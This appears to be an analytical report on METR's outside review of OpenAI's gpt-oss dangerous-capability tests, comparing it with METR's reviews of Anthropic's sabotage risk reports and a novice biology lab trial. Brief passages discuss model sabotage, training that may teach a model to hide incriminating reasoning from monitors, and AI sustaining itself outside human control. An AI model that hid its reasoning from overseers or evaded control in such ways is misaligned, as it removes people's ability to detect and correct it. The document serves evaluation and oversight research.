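OpenAI's claim to have added scaling plots for both biology and hacking is accurate. The paper has one for biology and two for hacking, although METR counted only the biology plot. The plot of repeated attempts at hacking challenges shows signs of hurried editing. In its caption, Wallace and colleagues write that the model would need hundreds of attempts to reach "our 50% professional human level performance", but in the text they use a target of 75% and say they have no human baseline for the cybersecurity tests. Such mismatches are common when people add material late, which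 fits OpenAI's account of adding the plots after the review, but they are also common in papers that nobody reviewed.

OpenAI says in the card's main text that it updated an out-of-date virology test to the latest version. The paper includes this update, but the scores in the card's main text still come from the old 350-question test. Neither document has results labelled as coming from the 322-question set that OpenAI says it also ran.

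OpenAI doesn't say who recommended the switch, but SecureBio is the likely source because it supplied both tests and was one of the reviewers.

OpenAI revised the card for a later web edition, adding a sentence saying that it had used jailbreak prompts on the rival open models. Readers of the original could learn this only from the paper. OpenAI did not fix the references to 350 virology questions and the "consensus" baseline.

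### Whether the advice moved any scores

To show that a recommendation changed a score, OpenAI would have to publish results with and without the change. The paper doesn't include a version of gpt-oss trained on everything except the data with planted errors, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of that data.

If the unofficial scores are right, all of the biology retraining together added about two correct answers on ProtocolQA, so the planted-error data can't have contributed much more than that unless other parts of the training made the model worse. On the hacking tests, the best-of-K sampling that OpenAI tried in response to reviewers added no more than four points. The correction to ProtocolQA may have changed the published numbers more, but neither the paper nor the card gives the old and new scores side by side.

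The reviewers therefore probably didn't raise gpt-oss's scores much, but their advice could still have made the results better evidence of what an attacker could achieve. If the model hadn't been trained on protocol errors, a sceptic could have said that it was bad at finding them only because nobody had taught it to. Wallace and colleagues can reply that it fell short of the experts "even with the additional targeted data".

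### The determination that gpt-oss was below High

The evidence that the reviewers influenced the determination is indirect. In the card, OpenAI summarizes the biology results by saying that gpt-oss does not meet its indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging and that the model handles only text, which limits its use for laboratory work that depends on images. The reviewers' advice is relevant to protocol debugging. OpenAI corrected one test of this skill, trained the model for it, and says it added another test because of the review. METR's recommendations went to both the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the internal group that made the determination. The SAG therefore based its conclusion partly on evidence that the reviewers had probably improved, and it could have read at least METR's criticisms.

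No public evidence shows that the reviewers moved the SAG toward a different conclusion. OpenAI states the SAG's finding three times in the card, in almost the same words. It doesn't say what papers the SAG received, whether its members asked for more tests or discussed the urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined, or whether the SAG had formed a view before the advice arrived.

One of the declined recommendations, to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds, might have directly affected the determination. If OpenAI had dropped the test at the time of METR's review without replacing it, o3 would have scored above the experts on every remaining biology test. OpenAI might have found other reasons to keep o3 below High, but no expert comparison would have supported that decision.

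OpenAI answered that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope, which is the clearest evidence of the limits of the reviewers' influence. They could get OpenAI to improve the tests it weighed, but before the launch OpenAI was not prepared to consider changing which tests counted.

The documents are even less clear about what a reviewer would have had to show for cybersecurity. OpenAI says in the card that it compares scores on the hacking challenges with thresholds set by its framework, but it gives no figure for them. Wallace and colleagues present their plot of repeated attempts as a way to estimate whether more attempts could bring the model to High capability on these challenges. The threshold may therefore be the 50% in the caption, the 75% in the text, or neither.

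### The decision to release the model

No published evidence links the reviewers directly to the release decision. They are unlikely to have influenced it, because OpenAI didn't ask METR whether to release the weights and didn't adopt the one mitigation METR suggested. OpenAI also says it compared gpt-oss with other open models "given our plan to release" it, so it was already planning a release when it designed the comparison meant to show how much risk the release would add.

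An indirect effect on the release decision is plausible. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote in both the abstract and the introduction that the results had contributed to the decision, and the reviewers had helped shape the experiments behind those results. OpenAI's leaders may have been more willing to release the model because outsiders had criticised the method and the researchers had responded. Or they may have already settled on the release and valued the review mainly because it made the decision easier to defend. The public documents fit both possibilities.

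It is also unclear which description of the results the leaders relied on. In the card, OpenAI writes that no open model consistently outperforms the others in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that their retrained gpt-oss is generally the most capable of the open models. Both statements are defensible, since a model can lead on average without leading on every test, but the card's version makes the release sound less significant. OpenAI credits neither statement to the reviewers.

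### What would show that a reviewer could have changed the determination

The list of 11 accepted recommendations doesn't show whether the review could have changed OpenAI's determination. If the determination would have been the same without the review, that could be because gpt-oss was well short of High, and OpenAI would have changed its conclusion if the reviewers' suggestions had shown otherwise. Or OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion whatever the reviewers found. It could have accepted the same recommendations in either case.

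Other records could distinguish them:

| Record | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds written before the tests, with the rule for combining them | Which results would have made gpt-oss High | OpenAI told METR it had such thresholds for biology and chemistry, but not what they were |
| Scores with and without each adopted change | Whether the advice moved the model towards those thresholds | Scores for the finished version only |
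| Dated plans for the new training data and TroubleshootingBench | Whether OpenAI would have done the work anyway | Nothing |
| The SAG's papers and its reasons | Whether it considered the declined recommendations, and what would have changed its mind | Its conclusion only |

The thresholds and the scores would be the most useful, because together they would show how close a recommendation came to changing the result. For example, OpenAI could have told METR in advance that it would call the model High if it beat the median expert on ProtocolQA and the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench. If METR had then asked for training data with planted errors, and the ProtocolQA score had risen from 26.5% to 28.2%, as in the unofficial figures, anyone could have seen that the request really tested the determination and that the model fell about 14 points short on ProtocolQA. If the model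 had passed both thresholds, OpenAI would have had to call it High or explain publicly why it hadn't.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, which is a little evidence that it can reach an unwelcome finding about its own systems. But OpenAI could still launch ChatGPT Agent by running it on its own servers with safeguards. A High finding for gpt-oss could have stopped the release altogether, so OpenAI was under more pressure to avoid one.

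OpenAI decides by overall judgement rather than fixed pass marks. The group making that judgement could still write down, before it sees the results, what sort of finding would lead it to call a model High or ask for more research, and afterwards record whether anything the reviewers proposed had produced such a finding. OpenAI could publish that record without releasing the confidential draft or the details of its training data.

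## How other outside reviews were disclosed

In its launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss*, OpenAI wrote that outside experts had reviewed its method, and it called the work "a step forward in setting new safety standards for open-weight models". OpenAI also printed some of the advice it had declined and gave its reasons, which was uncommon among the few reviews published in the following months. In other respects it disclosed less than Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did at about the same time. Anthropic let METR see more of the evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

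### Where the gpt-oss review fits

METR took the term "methodology review" from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which the industry body published the day before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Forum describes what its member companies do or are considering, not an agreed standard. It sorts outside assessments by purpose:

- In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests (replication), ask whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure (methodology review), or follow the argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion (holistic review).
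- In robustness assessment, outsiders apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.
- In supplementation, outside specialists help a developer that lacks the expertise or staff to do an assessment alone.

METR did a methodology review of the gpt-oss experiments, while SecureBio's tests of the retrained model were closer to a robustness assessment.

The Forum considers methodology reviews most valuable early, when the developer can still change the tests, and OpenAI asked for advice before it fine-tuned gpt-oss. The Forum also warns that such a review cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run. Replication can reveal these mistakes, and the Forum recommends it particularly for results close to a danger threshold. METR regarded o3 as close to the High threshold, and gpt-oss came near o3's scores on several tests, so there was a good case for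 having someone outside OpenAI rerun at least ProtocolQA.

OpenAI also gave its reviewers a narrower job than the Forum describes. The Forum has reviewers judge whether a test has the right difficulty to distinguish today's abilities from dangerous ones. OpenAI did not ask METR whether the reasons for its thresholds were valid. METR's unresolved request for clear criteria fits better in a holistic review. The Forum says reviewers need documents that reveal the developer's thresholds for that kind of review, and METR never saw OpenAI's.

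The Forum's principles for a good assessment cover rigour, expertise, access and security, but not publishing the developer's response to the advice. OpenAI therefore went further than its industry's guidance when it listed which advice it had accepted and which it had declined.

### Why OpenAI chose a review over independent testing

In its November 2025 post, OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work. Independent evaluators run their own tests, methodology reviewers critique OpenAI's tests, and subject-matter experts try a model and answer survey questions about it. The gpt-oss review is the post's only example of methodology review.

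OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss because few outside organisations could carry out fine-tuning on that scale. This is a good reason for OpenAI to do the training itself, since an outside team with weaker infrastructure would probably have produced a less dangerous model, whose low scores could have been falsely reassuring. But once OpenAI had retrained the model, outsiders could test it without training anything, as SecureBio did.

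OpenAI could also have used expert probing, as it had for ChatGPT Agent and later did for GPT-5. For those models, it gave a panel of specialists a version that answers any request, and they worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. High capability in biology depends on how much a model helps novices, so these scores are more direct evidence of it than a ProtocolQA score, although they rely on experts' guesses about novices. The closest equivalent that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss is SecureBio's manual red-teaming.

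OpenAI's reasoning is also in some tension with its threat model, which assumes an attacker with good infrastructure for reinforcement learning. If such infrastructure is so scarce that OpenAI could not expect a reviewer to have it, few attackers have it either, and the worst case is less likely in the near term. But the weights will stay public while the infrastructure becomes cheaper and more common.

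OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews again where outsiders can't practically run the tests or where no outside test exists. Because these reviewers don't run tests, they have no scores to publish, and readers depend on their opinions and on the company's account of how it responded to the advice. Gaps in either matter more than they would after an independent evaluation.

### METR's evaluations of OpenAI's closed models

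METR independently evaluated GPT-5 and, in November 2025, the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, running its own software tasks on the models and drawing its own conclusions about risk. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an even chance of completing tasks that take people about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to almost six hours. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 for the two dangers it studied, namely AI that greatly speeds up AI research and AI that can sustain itself outside human control.

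METR could not find out some of what it needed to know by testing, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that taught it to hide its reasoning. METR therefore used an assurance checklist, as it had for GPT-5. The checklist sets out the assumptions that its conclusion depends on, which METR asks the developer to confirm. The later report lists five assumptions and summarizes OpenAI's answers, which METR says it has not independently verified.

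A checklist like this would have suited gpt-oss. One of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was that it had told METR of any technique known to improve performance drastically. If OpenAI had also said publicly that its researchers knew of no method likely to raise the retrained gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, that would have answered some of the worry about weak elicitation. Readers would still have had to trust OpenAI, but it is easier to hold a company to a specific statement than to a remark about "limited" further gains.

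### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Five days after its account of the gpt-oss review, METR published a review for Anthropic on sabotage risk, the possibility that a company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The form of the two reviews can be compared, although sabotage has little in common with biological misuse of an open model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released their report together with METR's review and an internal review.

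In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the list of non-public material is long. Anthropic shared:

- the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review;
- sample data from its earlier tests of the models' behaviour;
- the evidence behind its earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds;
- answers to an assurance checklist and to follow-up questions.

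METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, but noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR rated 16 of the report's claims separately, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. It also agreed overall that the risk was low. In its account of the gpt-oss review, METR says whether OpenAI followed its urgent advice, but not whether it thinks gpt-oss-120b was below High.

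METR also counted its objections to Anthropic's report. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR says some of the remaining issues are new, so subtracting doesn't give the number resolved. As with OpenAI's 11 out of 22, readers can't learn much from these totals about how much the criticism mattered. But METR explains all twelve remaining objections in its own words and says how serious it considers each one, whereas eight of the recommendations OpenAI declined have no public description.

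The Anthropic review also shows a reviewer's influence more clearly than anything published about gpt-oss. Evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, so METR asked how much training might have discouraged the model from writing down anything incriminating. Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR described each step, so readers can see what changed and why.

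METR (2026) made this kind of comparison easier the following March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published its reviews of both the 11 February version and the revised 3 March version, and described the differences between them in an appendix. METR also saw five passages redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

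In May, METR (2026) again published two versions of its review, this time of a section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report. OpenAI did not make it possible to compare drafts in this way for gpt-oss.

The 2025 cases compare as follows:

| | gpt-oss | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Draft paper, training-data details, o4-mini results and transcripts | The model, its reasoning traces, OpenAI's assurances | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, checklist answers, one interview |
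| Did METR judge the conclusion? | No | It reached its own: low risk | Yes, it agreed |
| Who published METR's view? | METR, eleven weeks after the release | METR | METR and Anthropic, alongside the report |
| Could the company veto the text? | Yes; METR removed one passage | Yes | It reviewed the text and changed nothing |
| Was declined advice listed? | Yes, by OpenAI: 3 of 11 items, with reasons | No; METR was testing, not advising | No, but METR printed its remaining objections |

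OpenAI's disclosure was unusual by comparison because the company itself, rather than a reviewer, told the public about urgent requests it had refused. METR's review has no equivalent list of what Anthropic turned down, though readers can infer some refusals from the objections that remain in it. Readers of that review get METR's side more fully than Anthropic's, while readers on gpt-oss get mostly OpenAI's side, and OpenAI's is the only account they get of the three urgent refusals.

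### The right to change a reviewer's text

Anthropic, like OpenAI, wanted to read METR's text before publication. METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic and submitted its 2025 review to the company on the informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information but not approve conclusions about risk. OpenAI says it checks outside assessors' publications for both confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives a company more room to object, because a reviewer and a developer can easily disagree about the facts. METR reports that its conclusions did not change in either the GPT-5 or the gpt-oss case.

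Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether the stated reasons for them were good and whether the missing passages mattered to METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how its models differed in capability, and Anthropic added details to the public report. OpenAI could easily have asked METR whether the eight undescribed recommendations were important, which would have given readers some information without revealing the recommendations.

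METR later obtained better terms for a pilot project covering several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the agreements gave the participants no right to approve the industry-level publication. METR calls this a "meaningful improvement" over earlier arrangements but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

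### Whether OpenAI did it again

OpenAI's next open-weight models were the two gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, released in October 2025. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports no new malicious fine-tuning, outside review or list of advice. This is weak evidence that OpenAI abandoned the practice, because the new models were lightly changed versions of gpt-oss and a second review would have added little. OpenAI describes none of the releases it has listed since July 2026 as open-weight, so it has not had to explain a similar decision since then.

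The better test is the guidance OpenAI wrote for others. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends what reports by outside evaluators should contain. They should state:

- what claim the test is meant to support;
- what the tasks involve;
- which system the evaluators tested;
- how many attempts, how much computing and how much time they allowed;
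- how they drew out the model's abilities;
- how they checked for distortions, such as refusals or answers the model had already seen.

OpenAI's guidance does not ask developers to publish the recommendations they receive or their reasons for declining any. It is mainly about outsiders who run tests, so it largely does not cover a methodology review like METR's. Still, OpenAI had already published a list of recommendations for gpt-oss without disclosing anything obviously dangerous, but it did not propose that as a norm.

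On technical matters, the playbook is closer to what the gpt-oss reviewers wanted. OpenAI writes that evaluators estimating a model's capability should use the strongest credible set-up, including the tools, scaffolding and budget a capable user would reasonably have. OpenAI also advises them to call the result a lower bound if scores are still rising when the budget runs out. It cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

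If OpenAI had followed this guidance when it declined to use best-of-N scaffolding throughout the gpt-oss tests, it would have had to show that the scores on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench had stopped rising, or describe them as lower bounds. OpenAI doesn't credit the gpt-oss reviewers with this position. The playbook's examples come from newer models that use tools over long tasks, and they probably influenced the company more than advice it had received a year earlier.

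## Outside criticism and later evidence on the risk conclusion

The outside reviewers got OpenAI to change its tests, but nothing public shows that they affected its conclusion that gpt-oss-120b was below High capability. If that conclusion was already sound, the reviewers had little to correct. Commentators who examined it in the days after the release mostly thought OpenAI had behaved responsibly, but one who studied the biology results closely did not think they settled the question. Later research also bears on parts of the conclusion.

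### First reactions

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, praised the company for actually fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback, and sharing which recommendations it had and had not adopted, though he did not always follow its rationale. David Manheim, a researcher who is "not a fan" of releasing frontier models' weights, thought OpenAI had done it about as responsibly as possible, which he called "a very low bar". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected both comments in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a few days after the release. Mowshowitz himself approved of OpenAI's limits on both how dangerous the model could be and how far it could outdo existing open models. He called this the right rule, if different test results would have stopped the release.

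Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the biology results in more detail. He thought the choice of outside experts was reasonable and did not suspect OpenAI of picking friendly ones. He was also fairly happy with the tests, given that OpenAI had put only low to moderate effort into drawing out the model's biology skills. But he did not accept that the results ruled out High capability. He thought there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, prove to have met OpenAI's biological threshold, and guessed 35% for o3.

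These are one person's guesses, and they imply that OpenAI was probably right. But a one-in-four chance of being wrong is high for a release that nobody can undo. Greenblatt doubted the conclusion mainly because models like o3 already beat expert virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and no public test had shown that these models would not substantially help an amateur.

Greenblatt tentatively supported the release anyway. He guessed that it would cause around 2,000 deaths in expectation, an average across many possible futures, most of them without any attack. But he thought open models would help safety research, which he expected to reduce larger dangers later. Mowshowitz called the release a huge mistake, mostly because rival developers could learn from the model how OpenAI trains its systems. OpenAI had not asked METR for advice on either question.

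### Why doubt about o3 matters

On absolute risk, OpenAI argued that the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below High. Greenblatt also thought the models were close in ability, so he mainly doubted that o3 was below High.

Much depends on that claim, judging by his two figures. Assuming gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, there is about a 70% chance (25 divided by 35) that gpt-oss is High if o3 is. The gap between the two models is too small to offer much protection, so most of the reassurance has to come from o3 not being High, which the gpt-oss experiments did not test.

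Adler said OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment, and had then quietly removed it. If that applies to o3, OpenAI tested gpt-oss more rigorously than the model it used for comparison.

OpenAI's other argument, that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models, does not depend on o3. Greenblatt thought the tests supported this argument fairly strongly, but he considered added risk the less important question because a developer that asks only whether it is worse than its rivals can join a race to the bottom.

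He also noted that nobody outside knew what the experts thought of the overall result. He guessed that they were mostly happy with the quality of the tests once OpenAI had adopted their recommendations. An expert could be happy with the tests and still doubt that the results showed gpt-oss was below High. In its October account, METR did not make clear what the experts thought of the overall result.

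### Whether gpt-oss was weaker than its scores

Some users thought OpenAI's tests made the model look better than it was. Mowshowitz found many reports that gpt-oss reasoned well in science and mathematics but struggled elsewhere, including with tools, and had very little knowledge of the world. He also called its results on inventing facts "not great". Invented facts would be a particular problem for a novice following laboratory instructions, who may not recognise them. Some of the bad reports may have been due to companies hosting the model with the wrong settings.

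One person who replied to Greenblatt went further, arguing that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks and that it therefore posed almost no risk. Greenblatt found this plausible but pointed out that rival open models probably had the same fault, in which case the comparison with them would change less than the estimate of gpt-oss's absolute ability. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model appears more capable because test questions resemble its training data. OpenAI partly guarded against this by using unpublished questions in two of its four main biology tests.

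If these users were right, OpenAI's conclusion was better supported than its scores implied. But they were mostly describing the released model, and an attacker could improve its use of tools or give it a browser to make up for missing knowledge.

A broader complaint is that written tests miss much of what laboratory work requires. A person can know every step of a procedure and still contaminate the sample. The complaint applies to ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench as well as to the knowledge tests, because in all of them the model only answers questions and no one does any lab work.

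### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, but one of the two senior authors worked at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

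The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

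Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as the main outcome, and almost no participants completed all three.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
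| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without language models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with language models hindering novices or more than doubling their chance of success.

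The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 stages of the work, more people finished in the group with language models than in the group without them, and the group with models grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

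Nobody in the trial used gpt-oss. From the start, participants could use o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The trial therefore provides only indirect evidence about gpt-oss, through participants' use of o3, and the connection is loose because they could switch freely between models.

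The study is still the most direct evidence on whether o3 was High under OpenAI's framework, which depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what tools offered in 2021. The internet-only group had roughly what was available then. The results count somewhat in OpenAI's favour, since novices with o3 and several other strong models did not do dramatically better than that group. They don't settle the matter, partly because OpenAI has not published how large an improvement it would consider meaningful, so it is unclear whether a 1.4-fold gain would count.

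Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and cite OpenAI's paper for the phrase. Their participants had four hours of training in how to use language models and could not work on the tasks outside the sessions. A determined group could take much longer, use better software and train the model for the purpose. But the work was easier than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

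Among participants with language models, 60% uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The comparison was exploratory and covered a single task, so it casts only slight doubt on OpenAI's claim that a text-only model is less useful in the laboratory because it cannot look at images.

### Being right and being influenced

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss during the trial, so it couldn't have used the results. A study this long was also outside the limits on what METR could recommend.

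The trial gives some support both to OpenAI and to the reviewer who wanted ProtocolQA removed from the danger thresholds. The researchers chose their models partly for strong scores on tests including ProtocolQA, yet those models gave novices only limited help. That suggests benchmark scores are a poor guide to real help, much as the reviewer argued. But removing the test might have made o3 look more dangerous, while the trial suggests that benchmarks overstate the danger, so OpenAI could still be right about the model.

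Later evidence that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High capability threshold would make it more likely that the reviewers had little to correct, but it would not show whether OpenAI would have listened if they had found a serious error. Evidence that the model reached the threshold would be just as hard to interpret, because the reviewers might have missed the problem, or it might have been outside the scope of their review.

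Academic peer review also came too late to affect the release. Specialist reviewers accepted the paper by Wallace and colleagues for a leading 2026 conference, which supports the experiments more strongly than the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. That conclusion depends on whether o3 was below High, which academic reviewers could not check without OpenAI's unpublished thresholds.

### Later research on open-weight models

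Researchers have since endorsed testing models after malicious fine-tuning, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that developers do so before release. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests, and that the field had no standard procedure for them.

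Without a standard procedure, it is hard to know how far to trust OpenAI's result. Casper and colleagues note that the results of such tests depend on the training data, the settings and how testers draw out a model's abilities, and that a method that looks safe against one kind of modification can fail against another. They add that simple changes have sometimes made models perform well above their advertised level. OpenAI relied mainly on one approach, more reinforcement learning, and tried a few others briefly. The most convincing check would be for an independent team to retrain gpt-oss for biology and try to beat OpenAI's scores. Neither paper provides that check, because Hong and colleagues tested other models and Casper and colleagues surveyed the field.

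Casper and colleagues also describe OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology data as ineffective. Other researchers had used filtering to greatly reduce what their models knew about biological threats, so the failure may lie in how OpenAI did it. Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filtering to compare the methods properly. Greenblatt had also doubted that OpenAI's filtering worked, in August 2025. He would have expected a good filter to lower scores on the virology test a lot, and OpenAI's apparently had not.

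Better filtering might have left gpt-oss with less for an attacker to recover, and it is one of the few protections that can survive publication of the weights. But the reviewers could not have improved the filtering, because OpenAI had already trained the model and had excluded mitigations from the review. Filtering also protects less when a model has a browser. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text.

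### The dispute over small steps

The series of small releases that Wallace and colleagues warn about could reach High capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a score of 50 marks High capability, the best open model scores 30, and every developer regards a gain of up to 3 points as insignificant. After seven releases, the best open model could score 51, and each developer could truthfully say it had added very little.

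Mowshowitz thought gpt-oss was one of these steps. He saw a potentially substantial jump over the other open models in one of OpenAI's biology comparisons, and smaller differences elsewhere. He also said gpt-oss was much cheaper to run. It uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word, compared with 22 billion for Qwen 3, while Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters in all. He said OpenAI had released a better model because it was not better enough to matter, and "that process can then repeat".

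The case for judging by marginal risk is that one developer's restraint achieves little if others will release similar models anyway. Mowshowitz accepted this argument, within limits. The dispute is therefore largely about whether each release makes the next one easier to justify. The added risk from gpt-oss stays small if rivals ignore it, but if they use it as a benchmark for what is acceptable, it helps raise the limit for everyone.

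At least one developer has used gpt-oss as a baseline for judging its own release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared a new open coding model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick on chemical and biological tests. The new model scored at or below their level, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. This is a mild case, because Meta's model did not raise the frontier. But the reasoning works only if the earlier releases were acceptable, so any mistake about gpt-oss would carry over to Meta's decision.

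A fixed limit on absolute risk would stop the series. OpenAI applied one, but outsiders can't check where it is set, and the company's framework has an exception for when another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards.

By late 2026, developers were releasing much larger open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters that the company says advances the frontier of Western open-weight models and competes with larger ones such as GLM-5.2. Reflection AI trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for four weeks, and its scores were still rising when training ended. The run used roughly 7 million processor-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour, more than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. OpenAI saw only small gains from further training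 in hacking and protocol debugging, but a company with this much computing might do better. METR was not asked to consider that kind of actor.

As its safety figure, Reflection AI's abstract reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged across categories. The company also tested for biological and chemical weapons risks and had outside firms probe the model, including one that tested its hacking ability. But the refusal rate covers only the model as released, which is the weakness in earlier safety reports that Wallace and colleagues set out to fix.

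Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If the same lag holds for biology, which nobody has established, open models would have reached that level between January and July 2026. In that case, a developer that now compares its model only with other open models could find no added risk and still release a model that OpenAI would have treated as High in 2025.
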